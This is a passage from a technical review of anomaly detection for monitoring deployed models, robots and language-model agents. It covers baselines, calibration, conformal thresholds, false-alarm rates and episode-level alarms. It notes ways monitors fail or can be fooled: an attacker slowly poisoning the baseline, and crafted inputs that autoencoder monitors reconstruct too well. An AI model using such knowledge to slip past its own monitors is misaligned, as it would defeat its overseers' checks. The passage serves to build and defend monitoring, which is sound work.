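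Each extra division leaves less data per baseline. Four sites, 24 hours and five user groups make 480 combinations, so 10,000 cases leave an average of about 21 for each. One remedy is to divide by the factors that matter most and adjust for the rest statistically. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a study of AI tools that read chest X-rays, charts each vendor and each finding separately and adjusts for patients' age and sex, though according to the paper these may not capture every difference between patients. Another remedy is to pool contexts whose values look alike. *Energy-Efficient Hierarchical Federated Anomaly Detection for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) describes a separate threshold for each sensor as preferable when the sensors' data differ strongly, but uses one threshold for the whole network in its tests for simplicity.

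### Dependence between successive values

A long record can contain surprisingly little information, because successive values of a metric tend to resemble each other. A slippery floor affects a robot for minutes, and a confusing request affects several turns of a conversation. The effective sample size is the number of independent values that would determine the average equally well. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025) gives the general formula for n values

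n_eff = n / (1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/n) ρₖ)

where ρₖ is the correlation between values k steps apart and the sum runs from k = 1 to n − 1. If the correlation fades by the same factor ρ at every step, then ρₖ = ρᵏ, and for a long record the sum is close to ρ/(1 − ρ). The formula then simplifies to

n_eff ≈ n (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

With a lag-one correlation ρ of 0.8, 1,000 values carry about as much information about the mean as 111 independent ones (1,000 × 0.2 / 1.8). The true standard error of the average is therefore three times what the usual formula gives. If an operator ignores this and sets the limits for batch averages three of the formula's standard errors from the baseline, they are only one true standard error away, and about 32% of ordinary averages will fall outside them instead of 0.3%.

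The correlation depends heavily on how the metric is calculated. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) measured 66 metrics in 202 conversations between people and language models. The average lag-one correlation was 0.91 for running totals and 0.71 for rolling averages, but only 0.17 for a group of metrics based on how much the meaning of the text changes between turns. Rolling averages produce much of their own correlation because neighbouring windows share most of their values, so the raw values are worth storing too. Schessl's data come from four users, one of whom supplied 79% of the turns, so operators should measure the correlation in their own streams.

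Turns in the same conversation also share a general level, which the lag-one formula doesn't capture. A simple solution is to resample whole conversations. The operator draws conversations at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original record, computes the average, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of these averages shows how uncertain the baseline average is. When Schessl resampled whole recordings of counselling sessions instead of single utterances, the confidence intervals for a set of correlations widened by a median factor of 1.7.

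### Failures hidden in the record

Some failures get into the baseline because nobody noticed them. A reasonably good detector gives them high anomaly scores, which raises the threshold. With 1,000 calibration cases and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score. If 50 of the cases are unnoticed failures with the 50 highest scores, the alarm will catch only failures that score higher than about 40 of them.

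*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) measured this effect on six image collections, again with 5% contamination and a target false-positive rate of 1%. The actual rate was only 0.4%, but the detector caught about half as many outliers as one calibrated on clean data.

Some of the highest scores belong to good cases, so deleting them all without checking can raise the false-positive rate. It rose to 3.6% when Bashari and colleagues removed the top 5% this way. When they instead checked the 50 highest-scoring cases by hand and deleted only the confirmed outliers, they detected about 1.8 times as many outliers as with the contaminated set, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. Checking 50 randomly chosen cases and calibrating on the good ones detected nothing, because 50 cases are too few to support a 1% threshold. An operator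 with time to check only a few dozen cases should therefore start with the highest scores.

Failures with ordinary scores, such as confident errors, survive this cleaning but have little effect on the threshold. Even if all 50 hidden failures had the lowest scores in the set, the false-positive rate would rise from 1% to at most about 1.05%, according to a bound derived by Bashari and colleagues. Such failures do more harm in the fitting set, where they change how every case is scored.

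Deliberate poisoning is a harder problem because an attacker can choose the cases. Someone who can add to the record may submit unusual but apparently successful cases over several weeks, until the detector accepts that kind of case as normal. The operator can make this more difficult by limiting how much any one user or source contributes and by waiting for confirmed outcomes before admitting cases. The operator can also keep dated copies of the baseline to undo bad additions.

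### Harmless situations missing from the record

The opposite problem is a baseline that lacks situations the model handles well. Stocco and Tonella, in *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously*, studied this problem in a simulated self-driving car, with an autoencoder as the anomaly detector. In the same sunny conditions as the training data, the detector flagged 65 images, about 5% of the total, even though the car drove without failure. Some ordinary stretches of road were too rare in the training data for the autoencoder to learn them.

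Their framework adds such images to the fitting data automatically. For every image, it checks the reconstruction error and the driving network's uncertainty, which it measures with test-time dropout. A high reconstruction error with low uncertainty suggests a false alarm, so the framework stores the image and later retrains the autoencoder on it. Stocco and Tonella also tried using the car's distance from the centre of the lane instead of the uncertainty. Using the distance takes much less computation but recognised only about half of the false alarms, compared with well over 90% for the uncertainty.

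Retraining reduced false alarms from 65 to 1 in sunny weather and from 143 to 13 in light rain. Part of this improvement may come from driving the same simulated track again. The detector caught every real failure before and after retraining, but only two occurred, both in the rain, so this is weak evidence that it can still catch real failures.

The rule also relies on the driving network's confidence. If the network is confidently wrong, the framework can add its failures to the baseline as examples of normal driving. Stocco and Tonella acknowledge a version of this risk, in which the car behaves reasonably on an input the monitor should reject, and the monitor then becomes less sensitive to similar inputs.

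### When to renew the baseline

The clearest reason to renew a baseline is a new version of the model. *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro, 2019) describes SAMM, a system built at Feedzai to monitor fraud-detection models. SAMM compares the model's scores for the latest half-day's worth of transactions with its scores for the three days' worth just before. It raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a high percentile of past differences, and an algorithm called SPEAR keeps a running estimate of that percentile.

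In the data from one online merchant, the difference jumped when a new model went into service and then settled at a new level, so no single threshold suited both periods. Pinto and colleagues' threshold was about right for the new model but too low for the old one, and they suspect it caused many false alarms before the switch. Data scientists who first read the alarm reports for this merchant did not rate them significantly more convincing than reports from quiet periods. An operator can avoid this mismatch by tying each baseline to a model version and starting a new baseline at every deployment.

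A permanent change in the inputs can also make a baseline obsolete. *Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (2024) notes that every case after such a shift may look anomalous, and that collecting enough new data for both fitting and calibration takes a long time. If the refitted detector's anomaly scores have the same distribution as the scores from before the shift, the operator can keep using the old calibration scores. When the model itself changes, the operator can shorten the wait by running the new version on recent stored inputs before deployment.

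Sometimes a new threshold is enough. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes an industrial monitor that was trained on data from 2015 and did much worse on data from later years. Recalibrating it with data from 2017 adjusted the threshold without retraining the whole model. A gradual rise in the false-positive rate is a useful sign that a monitor needs recalibrating, provided someone checks that the flagged cases are harmless.

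### How renewal can hide a slow decline

A monitor that renews its baseline frequently can miss gradual change. The centres of SAMM's two windows are 1.75 days apart. If a model's average score falls by 0.001 a day, the averages in the two windows differ by only 0.00175, even after 100 days, when the score has fallen by 0.1. Pinto and colleagues designed SAMM to detect sudden changes over hours or days, so a second monitor is needed to detect slow ones.

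A fixed baseline helps, but it doesn't guarantee timely detection. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) describes simulated walking robots that ran normally for 300 steps, after which a steadily growing error distorted their velocity readings for up to 700 more. The detectors compared prediction errors with those from the first 300 steps. They almost always detected drift above a certain speed and almost never detected slower drift, though the slowest drifts might have become visible in longer runs. A one-legged robot often fell before any alarm, at one drift speed after an average of only 25 steps. That robot was unstable anyway, falling in about half of the runs with almost no drift.

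Automatic renewal doesn't repair the model either. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tests several ways to update a model or its acceptance threshold as the data change. After a change that made the model worse, even the best method left 37% of the time windows below the promised reliability. The paper concludes that a person needs to decide what to do about the model after a decline this large.

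The operator should therefore keep the original baseline and compare each proposed replacement with both the original and the current one, so that many small changes can add up to a visible difference. Before the replacement is accepted, someone should check the outcomes of a random sample of recent cases. A sample of 200 would be enough to reveal a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%. If errors have become more common, the operator should keep using the old baseline while repairing or replacing the model.

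## Flagging single cases that depart from the baseline

An operator may track several metrics for each case, such as entropy, feature distance and the share of assumption checks that failed. A one-class detector fitted only on data from normal operation combines these metrics into one anomaly score. The monitor flags the case if the score is above a threshold.

These detectors all rely on what *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (Emmott, Das and colleagues, 2015) calls the "outliers-as-targets" assumption, that the cases worth finding are also statistically unusual. The assumption fails when a confident error has ordinary values on every metric, or when a correct answer to a rare kind of question has unusual ones. The paper also points out that, without labels, the only way to define the detector's task is to choose its inputs.

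### Distance from the average

The simplest score standardises each metric, z = (x − μ)/σ, and adds up the squares. Standardising prevents a metric with large units from dominating the sum. But the sum ignores correlations between the metrics, so it misses cases in which two metrics that normally move together have moved in different directions.

The Mahalanobis distance, which the monitor can apply to a list of metrics just as it does to a network's features, takes these relationships into account. For two metrics with correlation ρ, its square is

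D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose a classifier's entropy averages 0.40 nats with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the distance of its inputs from the training data averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. The correlation between the two is 0.9, because the classifier is usually less certain about unfamiliar inputs. A new case has an entropy of 0.25 and a distance of 26. Each value is 1.5 standard deviations from its average, and about 13% of normally distributed values lie at least that far out. With z₁ = −1.5 and z₂ = 1.5,

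D² = (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 = 45

If the metrics are normally distributed, D² exceeds 9.2 in only 1% of nominal cases, so a value of 45 clearly warrants an alarm. The classifier's output has unusually low entropy even though the input is unusually unfamiliar, a pattern that a confident error can produce. If the entropy had been 0.55, D² would have been 2.4. The plain sum of squares is 4.5 in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

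The Mahalanobis distance works well for a handful of metrics whose nominal values form one roughly elliptical cloud, but badly when they form several. In the earlier example of typed and handwritten forms, a form with a confidence of 0.85 lies at the pooled average and scores zero, even though it is ten standard deviations below the average for typed forms. A Gaussian mixture model fixes this by fitting a separate elliptical cloud to each group. Adding metrics also increases the data needed to estimate the covariance matrix, which has 55 distinct variances and covariances for ten metrics and 5,050 for a hundred.

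Irrelevant metrics make any distance less useful. Suppose a fault moves one metric by four standard deviations. The squared standardised distance is 16, compared with an average of 1 for nominal cases. If the operator adds 99 metrics that the fault doesn't affect, the nominal average becomes 100 with a standard deviation of 14, and the fault raises the total to only about 115, roughly one standard deviation above average. Emmott and colleagues warn that people tend to include any input that might conceivably help, and believe irrelevant inputs do more damage in anomaly detection than in ordinary classification.

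### Distance from the nearest nominal cases

A nearest-neighbour detector stores the nominal cases and scores a new case by its distance to the k-th closest of them, where k might be 10. It doesn't require the data to have a particular shape, so it suits a baseline with several clusters or a curved pattern. The operator should standardise the metrics first and has to keep the nominal cases available at run time.

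If the nominal record contains at least k unnoticed failures that closely resemble each other, this detector can miss the next failure of that kind, because it will have k close neighbours and therefore a low score. A larger k protects against this but makes the detector more likely to flag good cases from small groups.

Another problem is that the same distance can be large in one part of the data and small in another. A gap of 0.03 in confidence is large among the typed forms, whose standard deviation is 0.01, but small among the handwritten ones, whose standard deviation is 0.05. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of nominal cases around the new case with the density around its neighbours, so the same gap produces a higher score among typed forms.

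### A boundary around the nominal cases

Support vector data description (SVDD) looks for the smallest ball that contains most of the nominal cases. It minimises

R² + (1/νn) Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

where c is the centre of the ball, R is its radius and ξᵢ measures how far case i lies outside it. The function φ transforms the metrics so that the ball can correspond to a curved boundary in the original data. The setting ν is an upper limit on the share of the n fitting cases that may fall outside. The anomaly score of a new case is ‖φ(x) − c‖² − R², which is positive outside the boundary.

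A one-class support vector machine (SVM) instead separates the transformed data from the origin with a flat surface, placed as far from the origin as possible. With the usual choice of φ, based on the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), the two methods find the same boundary. At run time, both methods use only the fitting cases on or outside the boundary, so they can be faster than searching the whole record.

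Choosing γ is difficult. If it is too large, the detector fits separate, tight boundaries around individual nominal cases and gives high scores to good new cases. If it is too small, the boundary is loose and can enclose failures. Testing on held-out nominal cases can show that γ is too large, but not that it is too small. The method's results also vary widely between data sets. In *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026), the one-class SVM had an AUROC of 0.607 on bank marketing records, the lowest of nine methods, but 0.983 on network traffic that contained denial-of-service attacks.

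### Random cuts

An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a case from the others. To build one tree, the algorithm takes a random sample of nominal cases, often 256, picks a metric at random and cuts the sample at a random value between its lowest and highest. It cuts each part again in the same way until the cases are separate or the tree reaches a size limit. Unusual cases tend to end up alone after few cuts. The score is

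s = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of cuts on the case's path over perhaps a hundred trees, and c is the number expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 cases. A case that takes four cuts scores 0.76, and one that takes 10.2 scores 0.5.

The method is fast, needs little tuning and doesn't depend on the units of the metrics. But each cut uses only one metric, so the forest is poor at detecting broken relationships between metrics, like the one in the Mahalanobis example. Its score also stops changing once a reading passes the edge of the nominal data. If the highest temperature in the fitting sample is 30 degrees, readings of 35 and 350 follow the same path through every tree and get the same score.

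### Reconstruction by an autoencoder

Autoencoders suit images and other inputs that have too many dimensions for a simple distance measure. In an easy example from *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022), a network trained on 60,000 handwritten digits receives a set of digits that includes one picture of a shoe. The shoe has the largest reconstruction error.

However, some inputs that look nothing like the training data have almost no reconstruction error. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves this for linear autoencoders. These networks compress the data onto a flat surface, such as a line or a plane, and perfectly reconstruct every point on that surface, however far it is from the training data. The earlier example of two temperature sensors that both read 60 degrees shows this. Networks with ReLU activations can behave the same way, because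 far enough from the training data, their units stop switching on or off and the network becomes linear.

Bouman and Heskes also trained an autoencoder on images of the digits 4, 5 and 7 and searched for inputs that it reconstructs too well. They found an image that resembled none of the three digits and had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. They constructed this image deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often such inputs occur in practice. Whether the problem occurred also depended on the choice of digits, the random starting point and the stage of training. An operator can run a similar search on a trained autoencoder before using it, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the autoencoder is safe.

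An autoencoder can also be a poor match for the model it monitors. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes this as the main criticism of one driving monitor, which is linked to the driving network only because both were trained on the same images. Stocco and Tonella explain that if the driving network handles more situations than the autoencoder, the monitor raises false alarms. If the autoencoder handles more, the monitor misses dangerous situations, which is worse.

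### No detector wins everywhere

The largest recent comparison is by Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026), in *MacrOData*, who tested 14 detectors on 2,446 data sets and fitted them on nominal cases only. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) compares 17 detectors on 47 data sets from ADBench, an older and widely used collection. The average ranks of four detectors show how much the choice of test matters (a lower rank is better):

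| Detector | Ding and colleagues, of 14 | *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 6.20 | 10.11 |
| Nearest neighbours | 6.68 | 7.54 |
| One-class SVM | 8.15 | 8.80 |
| Isolation forest | 9.56 | 6.04 |

The isolation forest came second of the 17 detectors in one comparison and last of these four in the other. One likely reason is that the forest works best when it is fitted to data that include anomalies, and Ding and colleagues left anomalies out of the fitting data, as an operator with only nominal data must. The two comparisons also used different data sets and performance measures, which may help explain the difference. In *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, no detector was best on more than about seven of the 47 data sets.

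Ding and colleagues argue that ADBench favours certain methods because its anomalies mostly resemble random noise spread across all the inputs. A plain nearest-neighbour distance finds such anomalies well, which would explain why it nearly matched much more elaborate detectors on ADBench. Röchner, Kammler and colleagues (2025), in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, see only minor differences between new detectors and established ones, and propose separate benchmarks for groups of similar applications.

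OutFormer, a foundation model for tabular data, had the best average rank in the tests by Ding and colleagues, at 4.84. Its developers trained it in advance on synthetic data, and it scores new cases by comparing them with up to 1,000 nominal ones, so the operator doesn't have to fit or tune anything. An ensemble of Gaussian mixture models came close, at 4.88, but ran much more slowly. Most of the deep networks that needed fitting did worse than many classical methods, largely because their results depended heavily on their settings. This is a serious drawback for an operator who has no examples of failures to use in choosing those settings.

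OutFormer's average rank was almost five out of 14, so other detectors still often outperformed it. The benchmarks are also mostly ordinary tables, such as fraud and fault records, rather than self-assessment metrics. For a few well-chosen metrics, the Mahalanobis distance and a nearest-neighbour detector are reasonable first choices. Both are easy to inspect, and a case that only one flags can reveal a second cluster or a curved pattern in the baseline. A foundation model is worth adding to the comparison when there are dozens of metrics.

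### A threshold from a fitted curve

To choose a threshold, the operator can fit a probability distribution to the nominal scores and find the value that only a small share should exceed. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) uses this method for the driving monitor that Stocco and Tonella later retrained. It uses a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, because the reconstruction error is an average of squared pixel errors, which roughly follows a gamma distribution if the individual pixel errors are roughly normal.

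On one set of nominal images, the best fit had a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives an average error of 0.038. With F as the cumulative distribution and ε as the acceptable false-positive rate, the threshold is

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

This gives about 0.056 for a rate of 5%, 0.065 for 1% and 0.086 for one in 10,000. A fitted curve supplies a threshold for very rare events even when the operator has only a few hundred scores, but those scores are too few to check the curve's accuracy for such events. In the earlier example from Olteanu and colleagues, two plausible curves gave frequencies for a reading of 105 that differed by a factor of more than a thousand.

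Stocco, Calzana and colleagues tested the monitor in 72 simulated drives, some in the sunny conditions of the training data and others in rain, fog, snow or darkness. The monitor had to raise an alarm several seconds before the car crashed or left the road. With their best-performing type of autoencoder and a target false-positive rate of 5%, the actual rate in sunny conditions was 4.6%, and the monitor anticipated 77% of the failures. With a 1% target, the actual rate was 0.2%, and the monitor anticipated 56%. They treat the match at 5% as support for the gamma curve, but it is weaker support than it seems because they fitted the curve to errors on single images and counted false alarms over windows of about three seconds, after averaging the errors of neighbouring images.

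Another network in the same study predicted each image from the ones before it. It separated dangerous windows from safe ones almost as well as the best autoencoder (AUROC 0.915 versus 0.924). But with the 5% target it raised no false alarms in sunny conditions and anticipated only 10% of the failures, because the fitted threshold was far too high. A bad threshold can therefore make a good detector nearly useless, and Olteanu and colleagues argue that setting the threshold should count as part of fitting the model.

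### Conformal p-values

An operator can avoid assuming a curve by ranking the new score among the scores of the calibration set. If s is the anomaly score of the new case and s₁ to sₙ are the calibration scores, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of sᵢ ≥ s) / (n + 1)

If three of 99 calibration cases score at least as high as the new case, p is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.04. A monitor with a 5% target flags the case because p is at most 0.05.

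The method assumes that the calibration cases and a new nominal case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution satisfy this condition. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper that uses conformal p-values to select generated designs, adds that the scoring function must be trained independently of the calibration data.

Under these conditions, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. With 99 calibration cases, a nominal case therefore has a 5% chance of being among the top five of the 100 scores, whatever the detector and whatever the shape of the score distribution. In general,

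P(p ≤ α) ≤ α

for a nominal case and any target α. This is the whole guarantee. It limits false alarms and makes no promise about catching failures, so even a detector that assigned scores at random would satisfy it.

Exchangeability fails when conditions change. When the weather and light changed in the driving tests, the best autoencoder's false-positive rate rose to 11.9%, against a target of 5%. Conformal p-values calibrated on sunny drives would have had the same problem. A robot's normal scores can also change from one step of a task to the next, and then a single threshold for all steps is not enough.

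With n calibration cases, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), so an operator needs at least 99 cases to flag anything at a target false-positive rate of 1%, and at least 9,999 at a target of one in 10,000. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, accept this limit in exchange for assuming so little, and note that an accurate probability model can be better at finding rare but extreme outliers. For targets between 1% and 5%, a few hundred calibration cases are enough, and the operator has little reason to rely on a fitted curve. For much lower targets, a fitted curve may be the only option, but its stated false-positive rate is then a guess.

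### How far the false-positive rate can miss its target

The 5% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have collected. An operator has only one, and its highest scores may by chance be unusually low or high. Bates and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, give the exact distribution of the resulting false-positive rate. If the scores are continuous and the cases are independent, the rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down.

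For 99 calibration cases and a 5% target, ℓ is 5 and the distribution is Beta(5, 95). Its mean is 5%, and its standard deviation is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 101) ≈ 0.022

or about two percentage points. About 90% of such calibration sets give a false-positive rate between 2% and 9%, and one in twenty gives more than 9%. The operator can't tell from the calibration set which of these has happened. Counting alarms on a separate test set of nominal cases helps, but that count has a sampling error too.

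More calibration data reduces the error slowly, and stricter targets need more of it:

| Calibration cases | Target | Standard deviation of the achieved rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5% | 2.2 points |
| 999 | 5% | 0.7 points |
| 999 | 1% | 0.3 points |

The standard deviation of the false-alarm rate, as a fraction of its target α, is roughly 1/√(nα), where n is the number of calibration cases. It therefore depends on nα, the number of calibration scores expected above the threshold. About 25 such scores keep the standard deviation to a fifth of the target, which takes 500 calibration cases for a 5% target and 2,500 for a 1% target. The operator needs more if successive cases resemble each other, because the effective sample is then smaller than the number of cases.

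An operator with little data can choose a stricter threshold to guard against a high false-positive rate, but the monitor will then miss more failures. With 99 calibration cases, flagging only cases with p ≤ 0.02 gives a false-positive rate of 2% on average, and the operator can be 96% sure that the rate is no higher than 5%.

### Reusing one calibration set

A deployed monitor compares thousands of new cases with the same calibration scores, so the new cases' p-values are not independent. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new case gets a p-value that is too small. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between the p-values of two nominal cases is 1/(n + 2), or about 0.01 with 99 calibration cases. The effect of this correlation is negligible when the monitor tests two cases, but not when it tests hundreds.

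Bates and colleagues demonstrate the effect on Fisher's method, a standard test for whether a batch contains any outliers. The method adds up −2 ln p over the batch and raises an alarm when the sum is larger than would be expected from independent p-values. When the batch contains three times as many cases as a large calibration set, the false-alarm rate is about 20% instead of the intended 5%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, it is above 70%. They derive a correction for batches, but a monitor that combines p-values continuously over time needs a different method.

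The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more robust. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of good cases among those flagged. To keep this rate at or below a chosen limit α, the operator sorts the p-values of m cases from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k cases. Bates and colleagues prove that the limit holds even when all the p-values come from one calibration set. Like the guarantee for a single p-value, this result holds on average over calibration sets.

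The procedure also needs a large calibration set when failures are rare. With α at 10%, it can flag only one case in a batch of 1,000 if that case's p-value is at most 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 calibration cases. With 999 calibration cases, no p-value can be below 0.001, so the procedure flags either no cases or at least ten.

For operators who want a guarantee for their own calibration set, Bates and colleagues increase the p-values by an amount that depends on the number of calibration cases. With 1,000 cases, one version of the adjustment turns a p-value of 0.025 into about 0.038. The adjusted values are valid for at least 90% of calibration sets, or another share the operator chooses.

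The adjustment makes the detector miss more outliers on some data sets than on others. On credit card data, with an isolation forest and a false discovery target of 20%, it reduced the share of frauds detected from 68% to 61%. On a set of handwritten digits, it reduced detection from 42% to 10%. On a third data set, the detector found practically no outliers with either kind of p-value, so its false-alarm guarantee was of no use. The adjustment makes most sense where false alarms are expensive, such as when each one stops a production line. A monitor that only sends cases to a reviewer can usually tolerate a false-positive rate somewhat above its target.

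### Why most alarms are false

Even a threshold that meets its target exactly can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases fail, and a monitor catches 60% of the failures with a false-positive rate of 5%. It raises 60 real alarms and 495 false ones, so its precision is about 11%, and it misses the other 40 failures.

It is easier to see what would improve this by writing the calculation as odds:

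odds of failure after an alarm = odds of failure before × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

Before the alarm, the odds of a failure are 1 to 99. The alarm multiplies them by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, 60/5 or 12, giving 12 to 99. For half of the alarms to be real, the multiplier would have to be 99. Catching every failure would raise it only to 20, so most of the improvement has to come from fewer false alarms. At a detection rate of 60%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.6%. Setting a threshold that strict accurately takes about 4,000 calibration cases, by the rule of 25 scores above the threshold. A stricter threshold also catches fewer failures, so in practice the false-positive rate would have to be lower still.

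Sampling error makes the precision hard to predict. If the operator in this example had only 99 calibration cases, the false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 9%. At a detection rate of 60%, the precision would be 23% if the false-positive rate were 2%, and 6% if it were 9%.

In the driving tests under changed conditions, about 6% of the windows that counted came before a failure, and the best autoencoder reached 28% precision with the 5% target. If only one window in 1,000 came before a failure, the same detection and false-positive rates would give a precision below 1%. According to Emmott and colleagues, anomalies make up between 1% and 10% of the data in most experiments, while estimates for many security applications range from one in 100,000 to one in a million. At one in 100,000, a monitor that catches 60% of failures with a 5% false-positive rate would raise more than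 8,000 false alarms for every correct one.

Many operators will set the threshold by how many cases their staff can review. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are failures and reviewers can handle 100 cases. The monitor then flags the 100 cases with the highest scores. If 30 of those are failures, the review is probably worthwhile, even though the monitor missed the other 70 failures. Olteanu and colleagues accept such limits as valid reasons for a threshold but want operators to state them explicitly.

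## Monitoring multi-step episodes of robots and language-model agents

A robot folding a towel or an agent rebooking a flight takes many steps before it succeeds or fails, so the operator has to judge the whole attempt, called an episode. The monitor gives each step an anomaly score and has to combine these scores into one decision. This is harder than judging single cases because normal scores differ between phases of a task, and a single bad step can ruin an otherwise normal episode. An alarm is also far more useful while someone can still intervene.

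### From step scores to an episode alarm

Suppose a threshold flags 1% of the steps in successful episodes, and each episode has 100 steps. If the steps were independent, 63% of successful episodes would contain at least one false alarm. Neighbouring steps resemble each other, so the real share would be lower, but probably still far above 1%.

The usual solution is to reduce each episode to its highest score and set the threshold on those values. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) does this for a two-armed robot. It first smooths the scores over the last 50 readings, giving the newest ones the most weight, so a momentary spike doesn't trigger an alarm. Steps within an episode are not exchangeable, but with one score per episode, the conformal guarantee requires only that the episodes be exchangeable. According to the paper, worn hardware, drifting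 sensors and changes in how people operate the robot can violate even this weaker condition.

Each episode supplies only one calibration value, so a recording with thousands of steps may supply only a few dozen. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* uses 19 successful episodes per task, the fewest with which a conformal threshold can meet the study's 5% false-positive target. With 19 episodes, the threshold is the highest calibration score. Even if nothing has changed since calibration, there is about a one in seven chance that the true false-positive rate is above 10%.

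Studies also differ in what they count as a detection. The surgical study counts a failed episode as detected only if the score exceeds the threshold at or after the moment the failure began. Xu and colleagues count any alarm during a failed episode, even one before anything has gone wrong. They also report how long the alarm takes and compare this with the average length of a successful episode. A later alarm is of limited use, because the operator could already tell from the elapsed time alone that the robot was overdue.

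### A threshold that follows the task

A fixed threshold has to be high enough to avoid false alarms in the most difficult phase of the task. Suppose a robot's anomaly score is normally about 1 while its arm moves through empty space and about 5 while it grips a cup. A threshold of 7 avoids false alarms during the grip but misses a score of 4 in empty space, which is four times the normal level. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) reports that its scores vary considerably within an episode and are often lowest at the start.

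A time-varying conformal band solves this with a separate threshold for each step. The operator splits the successful episodes into two groups and uses the first to compute the average score μ(t) at each step t. For each episode i in the second group, the operator finds the largest excess over that average,

dᵢ = maxₜ [sᵢ(t) − μ(t)]

where sᵢ(t) is the episode's score at step t. The threshold is

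η(t) = μ(t) + q

where q is the k-th smallest of the n excesses and k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 39 episodes in the second group and a 5% target, q is the second-largest excess. In the cup example, a q of 2 would put the threshold at 3 in empty space and 7 during the grip.

If episodes are exchangeable, a new successful episode has at least a 95% chance of staying below the threshold throughout. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses a similar band but takes the 95th percentile of the excesses without the small correction for sample size, so it treats its false-positive rate as approximate. If scores vary more in some phases than in others, the band's width can also change over time, as it does in Xu and colleagues' version.

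The band relies on episodes keeping roughly the same pace. If a robot pauses for a few seconds and then continues normally, the monitor compares its score while gripping an object with the threshold set for moving through empty space, and may raise a false alarm. Episodes of language-model agents are even harder to match step by step, since one request may take four steps and the next twelve. Their monitors usually apply one threshold to the whole episode.

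### Tracking a robot's assumptions

In assumption-alignment tracking, the designer lists the assumptions behind the robot's software and writes a checker for each. Cao and colleagues wrote more than 20 checkers for a simulated robot that drives through a maze to its charger. Some test the sensors, for example whether the camera image has little noise, and others test the surroundings, for example whether a path to the charger exists. The rest test whether the robot moves as commanded and whether its planning software produces sensible results, such as a consistent map.

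At each time step, the checkers produce a list of results v(t), which the monitor smooths:

f(t) = λ f(t − 1) + (1 − λ) v(t)

Cao and colleagues set λ to 0.3, a value they describe as subjective, so the newest result has a weight of 70%. If a checker returns 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, a single violation raises its smoothed value to 0.7. The value then falls to 0.21 and 0.06 over the next two steps. The monitor therefore reacts quickly but smooths out little noise.

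The assumption that the robot keeps getting closer to its charger often fails in normal runs, because even successful routes include detours, so treating every violation as an alarm would often raise false alarms. Cao and colleagues therefore gave the smoothed results to four one-class detectors fitted on normal data: a one-class SVM, deep SVDD (a neural-network version of SVDD), a convex hull and DBSCAN. The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains the normal points, and DBSCAN finds regions where the points are dense. The anomaly score is the distance from the boundary.

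They tested the detectors on the simulated robot under eight abnormal conditions, such as camera noise or a tendency to veer to one side. They also tested them on a real robot arm that arranged nine blocks on a table, with a vision system that sometimes failed to detect the blocks. The AUROCs were high in both cases:

| Detector | Simulated navigation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.959 | 0.928 |
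| One-class SVM | 0.960 | 0.893 |
| DBSCAN | 0.968 | 0.919 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.963 | 0.932 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic. Cao and colleagues tried many settings for most detectors, including 192 combinations for DBSCAN in navigation, and reported only the best AUROC. Computing an AUROC requires abnormal data, so an operator with only normal data could not choose settings this way. This probably inflated the figures only slightly, because the convex hull had just three settings to choose from and did about as well as the other detectors. The data split is a bigger concern, because they held out a quarter of the individual readings rather than whole runs. If readings from one run fell on both sides of the split, the normal test data would have resembled the training data more closely than data from a new run would.

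The AUROCs also measure how well the detectors recognise abnormal conditions, which do not always matter for the task. Altering the robot's speed lengthened the average trip to the charger from 96 seconds to 105, while camera noise lengthened it to 254. An operator would want an alarm for the noise but might not want one for the change in speed.

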